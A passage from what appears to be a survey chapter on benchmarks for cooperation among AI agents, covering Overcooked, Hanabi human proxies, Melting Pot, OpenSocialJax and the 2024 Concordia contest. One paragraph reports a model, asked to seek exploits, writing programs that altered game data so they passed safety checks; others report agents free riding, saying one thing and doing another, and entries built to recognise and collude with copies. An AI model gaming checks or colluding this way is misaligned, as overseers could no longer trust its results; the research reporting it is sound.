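- **Demo cook.** The informed player can show what to cook only by starting to cook it.

Practice with saved states no longer helps much, except in one kitchen. The table gives average returns, which can be negative because agents lose points for wrong dishes. The last column comes from Chirra and colleagues.

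| Kitchen | Self-play: own partner | Self-play: strangers | Saved states: strangers | Other-play: strangers | Programs by Claude Fable 5.1: strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 218 |
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 196 |
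| Demo cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 203 |

In 2025, Gessler and colleagues expected that progress would require fundamentally new methods. Chirra and colleagues instead gave language models the rules and up to two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners. The models had no access to programs from other sessions. Each model tested its program by having it play with itself, and Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote other partners for its program to play with. The finished programs run without the language model, and those from separate sessions worked together far better than any earlier method's agents. Programs written by different companies' models were also compatible.

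Familiarity with the benchmark probably doesn't explain this, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and its programs also beat every earlier method with strangers. But Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on similar text may find the same signals obvious. Hu and colleagues' original problem excluded such shared background, which people rely on all the time.

### Human proxies in Hanabi

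Hanabi players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints from the others to know what to play. The maximum score is 25, and three mistakes end the game with 0 points. Hints work much better if players share conventions about what they imply.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, had far more human data than Carroll and colleagues: 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. They first trained clones on these games. The two-player clones scored 0 in 11 and 18 per cent of games with themselves, often because they didn't know how to continue from positions missing from the data. A second stage therefore improved them through self-play while holding them close to the clone:

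$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left( \pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta} \right).$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from human play. The resulting *human proxies* scored 0 in at most 0.1 per cent of two-player games and still predicted 63 per cent of people's moves, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the clones. They gave hints about as often as people did.

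Melting Pot's public scenarios let contest entrants study the bots' code. Dizdarević and colleagues keep their proxies on a server, and researchers must register an experiment in advance to get a single run of 1,000 games. They may train on 3,079 published human games. These are the average two-player scores with the proxies:

| Agent | Uses human games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.04 |
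| Best response to a clone | Yes | 19.41 |
| Fictitious co-play | No | 14.01 |
| Other-play | No | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | No | 10.16 |
| Clone trained on the published games | Yes | 2.12 |

*Off-belief learning* performed best, ahead of every method that used the small human dataset. It has agents interpret a partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed reference policy, which discourages private codes.

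No one validated the proxies by having people play with them. The data also come from a single community, whose players follow strategies known as the H-group conventions, and other people may play differently. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents outperformed human experts with over 500 hours of experience when paired with a wide range of players. The experts did better only when paired with other experts.

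Chirra and colleagues tested agents both with these proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a hand-written bot that follows the basic H-group conventions:

| Agent | With the human proxies | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions in writing | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by a GPT-6 Astra program | 21.75 | 21.97 |

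The first two agents score almost the same with the proxies but differ by nearly 10 points with the bot. Written conventions helped Claude's programs with the bot and slightly hurt them with the proxies, although both partners are based on the same family of conventions. The best results came from a network that learned through self-play and was penalized for departing from the moves of a program written with those conventions.

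## Language models as players in grid-world games

A language model can play a game directly by reading a description of what its player sees and deciding what to do next. The language models that wrote programs for Overcooked and Hanabi did not play the games themselves.

### From pixels to text

To play this way, a model needs a *scaffold* (or harness), which is code that turns the game into text and the model's reply into moves. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one for Melting Pot. The code cuts the image into squares, compares each with hand-labelled examples, and lists what it finds with coordinates, such as yellow boxes at (13, 10) and (14, 11). The model replies with a short plan, for instance to move to a certain square or fire at another player. A path-finding algorithm then works out the individual steps.

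How the map is presented to a language model matters. In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) considered showing it as a grid of symbols, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble interpreting the grid, so the researchers used sentences with coordinates instead.

Small models also need help with movement. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) let a four-billion-parameter model choose the individual moves in Clean Up. In 5,250 decisions, it fired the cleaning beam 95.8 per cent of the time, did nothing the rest of the time, and never turned towards the dirt. Reinforcement learning on the same moves only raised the share of decisions to fire the beam to 98.4 per cent.

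Mao and Perrault then gave the model a menu of feasible tasks, such as eating the apple at a particular square, and had a planner work out the route. With the menu and further training, small models went from earning no reward to playing competently in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and Overcooked. But their reward was a poor measure of cooperation. In one Overcooked kitchen, the team's reward rose because one agent learned to do all the work while its partner stood idle. In Commons Harvest, agents preserved the apple patches much better than before, but their reward hardly changed.

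### What changes in the test

Melting Pot's protocol assumes that agents are familiar with the game but not with the other players. A language model may never have encountered either, but its training data probably includes a great deal about the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tit for Tat and the tragedy of the commons, and its prompt can explain the rules. The training data may also include descriptions of the bots. Agapiou and colleagues' 2022 report describes each bot in plain English and recommends how to respond to it, and the report had been public for a year when OpenAI released the version of GPT-4 that Cross and colleagues used. Keeping bots out of an agent's training games therefore no longer guarantees that the bots are unfamiliar to the agent.

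The score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. An agent can do badly because it misjudges the other players, because the model is bad at navigation, or because the scaffold leaves out something important.

With language-model players, much of the cost moves from training to testing. Cross and colleagues paid about $10 for each 1,000-step episode, which took 45 minutes. At that price, running a single agent through the final of the 2023 contest, which had 80 episodes in each of 51 scenarios, would have cost about $41,000. Studies of language-model players therefore tend to use very few episodes.

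### Guessing a stranger's strategy

Cross and colleagues' agent, Hypothetical Minds, forms hypotheses about the other player's strategy and tests them against what that player does. After each encounter in Running With Scissors, the model infers what the opponent played from its own objects and reward. It then writes a hypothesis, such as "this player always plays rock", and uses its best hypotheses to predict the opponent's next choice.

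Each hypothesis has a value $V$, which the scaffold updates after every prediction:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V).$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis once its value reaches 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row to get there, with its value rising to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. A wrong prediction then cuts the value to 0.23 and the agent starts looking for a better explanation, so it notices fairly quickly when an opponent changes strategy.

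Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 official scenarios from four Melting Pot games, with five episodes each. They compared it with three simpler language-model agents and two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and OPRE. These are the average returns in eight of the scenarios:

| Other player | Hypothetical Minds | Best simpler language-model agent | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors: always rock | **50.5** | 17.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
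| Running With Scissors: counters the agent's last choice | **23.2** | 21.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Cooking: skilled partner | **628.3** | 402.9 | 244.0 | 21.5 |
| Cooking: partner that never moves | **426.8** | 398.1 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: always cooperates | 78.7 | 87.2 | 40.0 | **102.5** |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: always defects | 21.9 | 24.0 | 9.1 | **34.5** |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: one-strike grudge-holder | 31.6 | 29.2 | 13.0 | **36.3** |
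| Prisoner's Dilemma: Tit for Tat | **52.5** | 42.2 | 15.4 | 37.4 |

Running With Scissors provides the best evidence of adaptation. The agent's reward was near zero or negative until it found a good hypothesis and then rose sharply, which suggests that it was learning about the opponent during the episode rather than just recognizing a bot it had read about. One of the simpler agents also made high-level plans and lacked only the hypothesis module, so the module probably accounts for much of the full agent's success. However, against the bot that counters the agent's last choice, the gap between these two agents was well within the margin of error.

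The cooking scores are less informative about social skill because Cross and colleagues explained the rules in the prompt, whereas the learning algorithms had to discover the soup recipe. Much of the gap in scores may therefore come from knowing the recipe.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OPRE had the highest return in eight of the ten scenarios, but it may not have adapted to its co-players at all. It earned 102.5 points with the unconditional cooperator and between 34 and 39 with defectors, grudge-holders and ordinary Tit for Tat, roughly what an agent would earn by defecting on everybody. Cross and colleagues suggest that it also collected objects more efficiently. That would explain its lead against the unconditional defector, since an agent can do little in that scenario except defect back.

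Hypothetical Minds did better with Tit for Tat because it cooperated more consistently and sometimes forgave a defection. It also persuaded some initial defectors to cooperate by punishing them first. But it scored only 31.6 with the grudge-holder, compared with 52.5 with Tit for Tat. The higher score is roughly what steady cooperation earned at its pace, so the lower one suggests that it often defected and lost the grudge-holder's cooperation for good. An agent that needs several encounters to confirm a hypothesis is at a disadvantage with a partner that never forgives a defection.

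All 30 scenarios have a single focal player, so they do not show whether a group of such agents could sustain cooperation when strangers join. Agents can also reason too much about each other, as well as too little. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that coordination suffers when agents' depths of reasoning are mismatched. For example, two people who meet in a corridor may both step aside because each expects the other to walk straight on. The paper's agent estimates how deeply its partner reasons and adjusts to match, which helped in a repeated matrix game, two navigation tasks and Overcooked.

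### Agents told to cooperate

Mosquera and colleagues had groups of three agents play Commons Harvest, giving them different personalities in the prompt and running each version ten times. GPT-4 chose the actions, and GPT-3.5 did most of the planning and reflection.

Agents told to be cooperative earned the least, and agents with no assigned personality earned the most. The cooperative agents seemed to equate cooperation with not attacking, although zapping other players was the only way to stop them from overharvesting. The instructions made little difference to how often agents approached the last apple of a tree, so the "cooperative" agents were no better at conserving apples. On a map with only one tree, no group kept it alive long enough to gain much from it.

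In another experiment, two of these agents played with two of Melting Pot's own bots, which overharvest and attack. The bots earned more on average, but at least one agent outscored a bot in half of the runs. The game was smaller than the official scenario, so the results cannot be compared with Melting Pot scores.

The agents did use information about one another when they had it. Mosquera and colleagues told all three that one of them, Pedro, was selfish and a threat to the trees. The other two then aimed 86 per cent of their attacks at him, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they chose targets at random. The experiment did not require them to work out for themselves which agent was selfish.

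These results come from 2023 models and are now mainly of historical interest. The confusion between being cooperative and being peaceful is still a reason to write prompts carefully, because a helpful-sounding personality can make an agent worse at protecting a shared resource.

### Programs that play in the model's place

Having a language model write a program takes much less computation than asking it about every step, because the finished program can play any number of episodes without the model. Gallego, who had language models write programs for a ten-player Clean Up, also tested what information helped the models write better ones. The group's reward per step reached 1.79 when Gemini 3.1 Pro received only the average reward of its last program, and 2.75 when it also received measures such as equality and sustainability.

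Gallego's explanation is that having too few or too many cleaners in Clean Up can produce the same low reward, but the two mistakes need opposite corrections. Too few cleaners let pollution stop the apples from growing, while too many waste time and lose 1 point per cleaning shot in this version. The extra measures help distinguish the mistakes, since too few cleaners lead to low sustainability and too many to low equality. In Gathering, which has no cleaning, the extra information made almost no difference (4.59 against 4.58). The explanation fits both games, but each average comes from only three runs, and the ranges for Clean Up overlap.

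*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* adds a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which rewrites the first one's prompts, feedback and helper functions. The choice of goal had a large effect on how the resulting programs shared the work. These are the averages with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the program-writer:

| Goal | Group reward per step | Equality | Lowest player's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
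| Highest return for the worst-off player | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

When the goal was to maximize total reward, some players cleaned permanently and lost points. The programs took turns cleaning when the goal was instead to maximize the worst-off player's reward, using each player's ID number and the current time to decide whose turn it was. This was much fairer and barely reduced the group's total reward.

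However, this is not evidence that self-interested players would agree to take turns. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* acknowledges that when one program controls every player, the social dilemma becomes a scheduling problem. A rota based on ID numbers could easily fail if three free riders joined, because they would ignore their shifts.

Access to the whole game also makes cheating possible. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it wrote programs that changed the game's data to move their player straight onto apples or disable rivals. The safety checks did not distinguish reading the data from changing it, so the programs passed.

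### Hidden rules in OpenSocialJax

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues made Clean Up and Commons Harvest less predictable by hiding some of the rules. Five agents play on the same map, under the same hidden rules, for five trials of up to 400 steps. The players and apples reset between trials, but agents keep what they have learned.

In the first game, OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades, and agents have to lighten dark waste in stages before they can clear it. They do this with tools made by picking up two parts in the right order. There are four kinds of part, which gives 16 ordered pairs, and the game assigns seven different cleaning effects to seven of these pairs. The number of possible assignments is

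$$16 \times 15 \times 14 \times 13 \times 12 \times 11 \times 10 = 57{,}657{,}600.$$

In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and pass through three stages of ripeness. Each colour has two hidden rankings of the stages, one by points and one by speed of regrowth. Three stages can be ranked in six ways, so the ten rankings have $6^{10} = 60{,}466{,}176$ possible combinations.

No model could have memorized the right answers, but most sets of rules in OpenCleanup differ only in which pair does which job, so there is less variety than the number of sets implies. Because one colour of waste dominates each episode, a team mostly needs two tools that lighten waste and one that clears the main colour.

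The prompt describes the social problem openly, stating that cleaning helps everyone and that a patch of trees eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial. It also states that only an agent's own apples count towards its score, so an agent that free rides is following its instructions.

These models choose every step and turn themselves, unlike the 2024 agents. The scaffold gives each model a text map of its 11-by-11 view, a list of what each available action would do, and a record of the rules it has already established. Each model also writes notes on strategy and condenses them into a short list of lessons after each trial. It never sees the others' scores or notes and cannot talk to them.

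### Teams of one model

Guo and colleagues first tested eight models in teams of five copies, using three seeds per game. Each seed sets the map and the hidden rules. The table shows when a team ate its first apple in OpenCleanup and three results from OpenHarvest.

| Model | First apple, trial 1 (step) | First apple, trials 2–5 (step) | Apple values known by the end | Apples eaten at their best stage | Average return in OpenHarvest |
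|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 157 | 47 | 76% | 72% | **13.5** |
| GPT-6-Sol | 145 | 74 | 78% | 52% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 209 | 179 | 72% | 46% | 9.3 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 142 | 94 | 63% | 42% | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 299 | 188 | 76% | 37% | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 237 | 153 | 73% | 37% | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 390 | 257 | 69% | 37% | 8.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 170 | 75 | 71% | 35% | 8.3 |

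Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest returns in both games. All the models learned from the first trial of OpenCleanup, but learning the rules did not guarantee good play. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash learned as many apple values as Claude Opus 5.5 but ate only half as large a share of its apples at the best stage. DeepSeek ran with reasoning turned off, so it can probably do better. Only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol clearly beat a simple script that ate apples as soon as it could.

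To see how widely a team shared the cleaning, Guo and colleagues calculated an *effective number of cleaners*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the waste cleared. If all five agents clean equally, the number is 5. If three of them do 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the work, it is about 2.6.

This number fell over the trials for every model except the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning to use the tools. A fall can mean that agents are specializing sensibly, so the total amount of cleaning also matters. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning and maintained their returns, which looks like specialization. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less, which looks like free riding.

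An agent can learn to rely on its teammates' cleaning, as one GPT-6-Luna team shows. In the team's second trial, one agent ate 39 apples without firing a shot or entering the river, while another cleared 49 squares of waste and ate nothing. The first concluded that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". Its own experience supported this, because it saw how many apples it had eaten but not how many its teammate had missed by cleaning.

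In OpenHarvest, every team exhausted the orchard before the end of every trial. Claude Opus 5.5's teams made it last much longer than the other teams did, and did best in the second trial. From the third trial on, nearly all of its agents decided that saving apples was pointless because their teammates would take them. The teammates were copies of the same model, but Guo and colleagues had not told the agents this, and the agents had no way to make promises to one another.

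### One cooperator among four other models

Guo and colleagues then formed a team of five different models: Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-6-Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. This is a form of cross-play because different companies trained the models separately.

In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the one made up of Claude Opus 5.5 copies. The models that cleaned least gained the most, while Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less than it had among copies of itself.

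In OpenHarvest, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped leaving apples to regrow once it saw the other models stripping the patches. Its return fell to their level, and the orchard disappeared as fast as it did in teams made up only of those models.

Claude Opus 5.5 may have been pursuing its own score in both games, even though it looked altruistic in OpenCleanup and selfish in OpenHarvest. Guo and colleagues measured the incentives by telling some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the group and others to care only about themselves. In OpenCleanup, a lone cooperator among four selfish players earned more than players did when everyone was selfish, because there are no apples without cleaning. In OpenHarvest, selfish players always earned more than cooperative ones. It was therefore reasonable for Claude Opus 5.5 to clean when its teammates wouldn't and to eat quickly when they did. Guo and colleagues did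 not test whether it could have earned more in OpenCleanup by cleaning less.

The mixed-team results are evidence that a language model can adapt to what unfamiliar players are doing without further training. They also show that good results among copies of the same model may not carry over to teams with other players, as with the self-play scores of older agents. But three seeds and a single line-up are too few to establish how often either happens. All five players also used the same scaffold and prompt, and they played five trials together, so they were no longer unfamiliar to one another by the end.

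Unlike Melting Pot, the test has no fixed background population. Each model plays with four others, so replacing one changes the task for the rest. A newer model's score would be comparable only if it played with the same four partners, and companies may withdraw those models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, whose programs coordinated well in Overcooked, were not among the eight models tested. Testing another model is also slow, since an episode with five agents can require 10,000 replies.

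The ban on communication may matter most in OpenHarvest, where these agents could only watch and zap one another. People who share an orchard can agree on a quota and complain when somebody breaks it. One Claude Opus 5.5 agent identified the player that was stripping the patches and zapped it once or twice, but the player carried on. Agents can talk to one another in Concordia, which Smith and colleagues used for the 2024 contest.

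## Concordia and the 2024 contest for language-model agents

Concordia is a software library for simulating groups of language-model agents, which Google DeepMind released in 2023. The Cooperative AI Foundation used it in 2024 for a successor to the Melting Pot contest. Players in Concordia can promise, threaten and bargain in ordinary English, whereas players in Melting Pot move around a grid and fire beams. A language model simulates the world and decides what the players' actions achieve.

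### A world run by a storyteller

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) took the idea for Concordia from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which each player says what their character tries to do and a *game master* describes the result. In Concordia, language models play the characters and the game master.

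An agent's long-term memory is a list of English sentences about what it has experienced. The list soon becomes too long to read before every decision, so *components* pick out what matters. A typical component retrieves relevant memories, asks the model a question about them and keeps the answer as a short statement. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest three questions from the social theorists March and Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? A component can also use ordinary code, for example to work out how hungry a character is from what it has eaten.

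Let $\mathbf{m}_t$ be the agent's memory at step $t$, and $\mathbf{z}_t$ the current statements of all its components. The language model $p$ produces an action $a_t$ and then updates each component $i$:

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t)), \qquad z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t)).$$

The functions $f^a$ and $f^i$ assemble the prompts, and $\sim$ means that the model samples its answer, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Memory affects the action only through the components. If no component includes the fact that a neighbour broke a promise last week, the agent can't take it into account.

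The game master has a memory and components too, but its components describe the state of the world. If $\mathbf{w}_t$ stands for their statements, the game master responds to each action with an *event statement*,

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{w}_t), a_t),$$

which becomes the official record of what happened. It then tells each character what that character would have noticed. It also keeps track of *grounded variables*, quantities such as money or votes that have to stay consistent. If a character with two coins tries to pay five, the game master can rule that the payment fails.

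### One round of haggling

In Haggling, one of the contest's games, merchants in Fruitville negotiate the price of fruit. Smith and colleagues quote lines from a game in which Maeve Parsnipvale is selling bruised apples to Linnea. The offers below come from those lines, and the other details illustrate the general procedure.

1. The game master tells Maeve that Linnea has offered one coin per apple.
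2. Maeve's components update their statements. One might now say that she is a seller with bruised stock, and another that she asked for one and a half coins last time.
3. The model reads these statements and produces her reply. She says that one coin is a bit low and asks for one and a quarter.
4. The game master records the offer as an event and tells Linnea about it.
5. Linnea's components and model go through the same steps, and she accepts, refuses or makes another offer. If she accepts, the game master updates both characters' coins and apples.
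6. At the end, a reward model, which also relies on a language model, turns the outcome into a number for each player.

The organizers then rescaled the numbers so that the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario became 0 and the highest became 1. Suppose that an apple costs the seller 1 coin, that the buyer can resell it for 3, and that all prices fall between these values. With these invented numbers, the possible outcomes include the following:

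| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's rescaled score | Share of players who cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sale at 1.25 coins | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Sale at 2 coins | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Sale at 2.75 coins | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 1 |

In the last column, any agreed sale counts as cooperation, as in the general protocol that Smith and colleagues propose. According to their appendix, however, the contest itself scored agents on their individual returns, so an agent could raise its score by driving a harder bargain, as long as the other side still accepted. This scoring discourages selfish play less than the protocol suggests, but a merchant still has a reason to reach an agreement, because it earns nothing without a sale.

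### From grid worlds to stories

The contest took the structure of its test from Melting Pot. In the contest, a substrate is a setting and a set of rules that the game master applies. The background population is a group of characters whose strategies the designers chose, such as naive altruism, stubbornness or conditional cooperation. The contest also kept the resident and visitor modes.

The contest had five substrates. Before it began, the organizers tagged them with the skills they expected agents to need.

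| Substrate | What the players do | What makes it difficult | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Merchants negotiate prices | Each side wants a better price but needs the other's consent | Negotiation, calculation |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub | They have different favourites, and a pub may close unexpectedly | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike | A strike works only if enough workers join, and those who keep working earn wages | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
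| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | A contestant can say one thing and do another | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
| State Formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | They also have to satisfy influential people at home | Negotiation, persuasion |

Presenting a familiar dilemma as a strike or a television show is meant to keep a language model from relying on what it has learned about that dilemma. Vezhnevets and colleagues warned in 2023 that simply asking a model to play the Prisoner's Dilemma isn't a valid experiment, because the model has been trained on many papers about it. A different story with the same incentives probably only reduces this problem, since a capable model can recognize a dilemma behind a story, though Vezhnevets and colleagues noted that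 many researchers think it avoids the problem.

The final used 14 held-out scenarios built on the same five substrates. The organizers changed the time and place of the story, the number of players and the background characters. They also gave each character its own memories and personality, which the entrants didn't know in advance.

In Melting Pot, researchers train a separate population for each game. A Concordia entrant submitted a single agent, which had to haggle in one scenario and organize a strike in another. The Concordia contest tests generalization more broadly because the agent can't rely on a routine that suits only one game.

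Entrants wrote only the scaffold and did not train a model. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, with a limit on the number of model calls per step. The organizers chose Gemma because it performed best for its price at the time. Because every team used the same model, no team could win by paying for a better one, and differences between entries came from the scaffolds and chance.

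### Scores in the held-out scenarios

The contest attracted 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts. In the end, 25 teams submitted a final agent.

Their average rescaled score was 0.426, but the average varied greatly between scenarios, exceeding 0.5 in several and approaching 0.9 in one. A score of 1 stands for the theoretical maximum rather than, as is usual in Melting Pot, the best agent tested, so adding a new entrant doesn't change anyone else's score. But the agents may not all be able to reach that maximum at once. In the invented haggling example, two equally tough merchants who meet in the middle get 0.5 each, and neither can do better without the other doing worse. An average of 0.426 therefore doesn't mean that the agents missed more than half of their chances to cooperate.

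The organizers included a simple baseline, the *rational agent*, which gives a more informative comparison. Of the 25 entries, 15 ranked above it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's summary of the results, *Concordia Contest*, also counts 15 submissions that beat the best baseline. However, when Smith and colleagues allowed for chance and for differences in difficulty between scenarios, only five agents were clearly better than the rational agent. Most of the others were about as good, and some were clearly worse. For most teams, months of work on scaffolds therefore produced little or no improvement that the test could detect.

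### Ranking by Elo and by vote

The organizers ranked agents mainly by *Elo rating*, a system best known from chess. If two agents have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the standard formula gives the chance that A beats B as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After each comparison, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, and the change is larger after an upset. In the first stage of the final evaluation, entrants played with background characters rather than each other, so a "win" presumably meant a higher score in the same scenario. The top entry was rated 1588 and the rational agent 1477, which implies that the top entry would win about 65 per cent of their comparisons. It would win about 52 per cent against the runner-up, which was rated 1577.

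Smith and colleagues report five finalists in some places and six in others. Their results tables list six agents in the last round: the top five entries and the rational agent, which had finished sixteenth. The sixth-placed entry missed the last round by four Elo points. The finalists then played with one another.

As a check, the organizers also ranked the agents with voting methods, which treat each scenario as a voter that prefers agents with higher scores:

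- **Copeland's method** gives an agent one point for every rival that it beats in a majority of the votes and half a point for a tie.
- **Ranked pairs** takes these head-to-head results in order, starting with the most lopsided, and accepts each one unless it would create a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.
- **Iterative maximal lotteries** looks for the agent, or the random mixture of agents, that no rival would beat on average. It ranks these first, removes them and repeats the search.

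The table shows the finalists' places, with "=" for a tie. In the last round, the three voting methods all gave the same order.

| Agent | First stage: Elo | First stage: lotteries | First stage: Copeland | First stage: ranked pairs | Last round: Elo | Last round: voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 | 5 |
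| cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | **1** | **1** |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rational agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 | 6 |

MegaMind came first or joint first under all four methods in the table, and under Copeland's method it beat all 25 other agents head to head. An experimental method that treated every run as a separate election put fluffyagent narrowly ahead of MegaMind. The other agents' ranks varied much more between methods. The eventual winner, cgcal, ranged from second to eighth in the table and came thirteenth under the experimental method. If the organizers had picked the top five by ranked pairs, cgcal would not have reached the last round.

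In the last round, all the methods agreed on the top three. The Copeland scores were 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each finalist beat every agent below it.

MegaMind did best with the organizers' characters but fell to fourth or last place when it played with other finalists. Under Elo, it finished below the baseline it had beaten easily in the first stage. It used the same scaffold and language model both times, so the change of co-players probably explains much of the difference. Chance may also have contributed, as only 128 Elo points separated first place from last, which means the top agent would be expected to beat the bottom one about 68 per cent of the time.

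### The leading scaffolds

The finalists' own descriptions in the appendix to Smith and colleagues' paper are short, but they show quite different ideas:

- **cgcal**, by Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, looks for common ground among the other characters while keeping its own expected profit in view.
- **fluffyagent** works in three stages. It infers how the situation works and what the others are like, reasons about this with a prompt based on game theory, and then combines everything to choose an action.
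- **The loss-aversion agent** gives each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the lowest expected loss.
- **super_agent** considers each character's personality and state of mind, then follows a cautious strategy adapted to the scenario.
- **MegaMind** has several "expert" personalities and chooses whichever seems best suited to the other players' past behaviour.

Three of these five explicitly tracked their own profits or losses, as did the sixth-placed entry, which chose whatever action reduced risk. An entry called FairAltruisticV2 finished twenty-first. The last-placed agent used more elaborate social reasoning, answering layers of questions about emotions, social standing and group dynamics before acting. These scaffolds differ in many ways at once, and nobody tested their components separately, so the results don't establish that cooperative agents mainly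 need to protect themselves.

Two teams designed their agents to recognize copies of themselves, an idea that had helped to win the 2023 contest. Secret AIgent tried to detect clones and cooperate with them, and Sherlock switched strategies depending on whether it found potential colluders. They finished twentieth and twenty-third by Elo, both below the rational agent. Recognizing copies may be less useful when players gain mostly by making deals with outsiders. Or Gemma 2 may have been unable to identify copies reliably from conversation, whereas the hand-written programs of 2023 could check an exact sequence of moves.

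The descriptions also record what the teams intended, and their agents did not always behave that way. Smith and colleagues had a language model compare the code with logs of play and found inconsistencies. Entrants reported the same problem, with agents saying one thing in conversation and then doing another. The winner may therefore have succeeded less because of its stated idea than because of details missing from its description.

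### Skills that agents seemed to lack

Smith and colleagues estimated how each scenario tag affected scores. The tags for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered an average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. They also inferred agents' ability profiles, using the same kind of model as in the 2023 contest. These profiles suggest that persuasion was the main skill separating the best agents from the rational agent, and that the weakest agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

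Smith and colleagues take the negative effects as a sign that the benchmark measures the abilities it targets. The organizers did assign the tags before seeing any results, but five substrates are too few to separate eight skills. Every substrate except Haggling has the persuasion tag. If agents score higher in Haggling for some other reason, such as a payoff scale on which average play earns more, persuasion will look difficult. Only Pub Coordination has the coordination tag, so the effect of coordination is equally hard to separate from the effects of that substrate's other features.

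Changing one demand within the same game would provide stronger evidence. For example, the designers could compare a strike that all the workers already want to join with one that half of them need convincing to join. If scores fell only in the second version, the need for persuasion would be a much more likely cause.

### A small model as player and judge

Entrants named the language model's limits as their biggest obstacle. Gemma 2 sometimes strayed from its task, lost track of its goals or produced text unrelated to the game. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such failures limit what the contest can show about cooperation. The scores don't distinguish an agent that forgets it is on strike from one that deliberately breaks the strike.

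Fourteen of the 20 teams that answered a survey said they were short of computing resources, and some complained that the organizers had changed the evaluation model partway through. Many teams may therefore have had too few test runs to tell a real improvement from luck.

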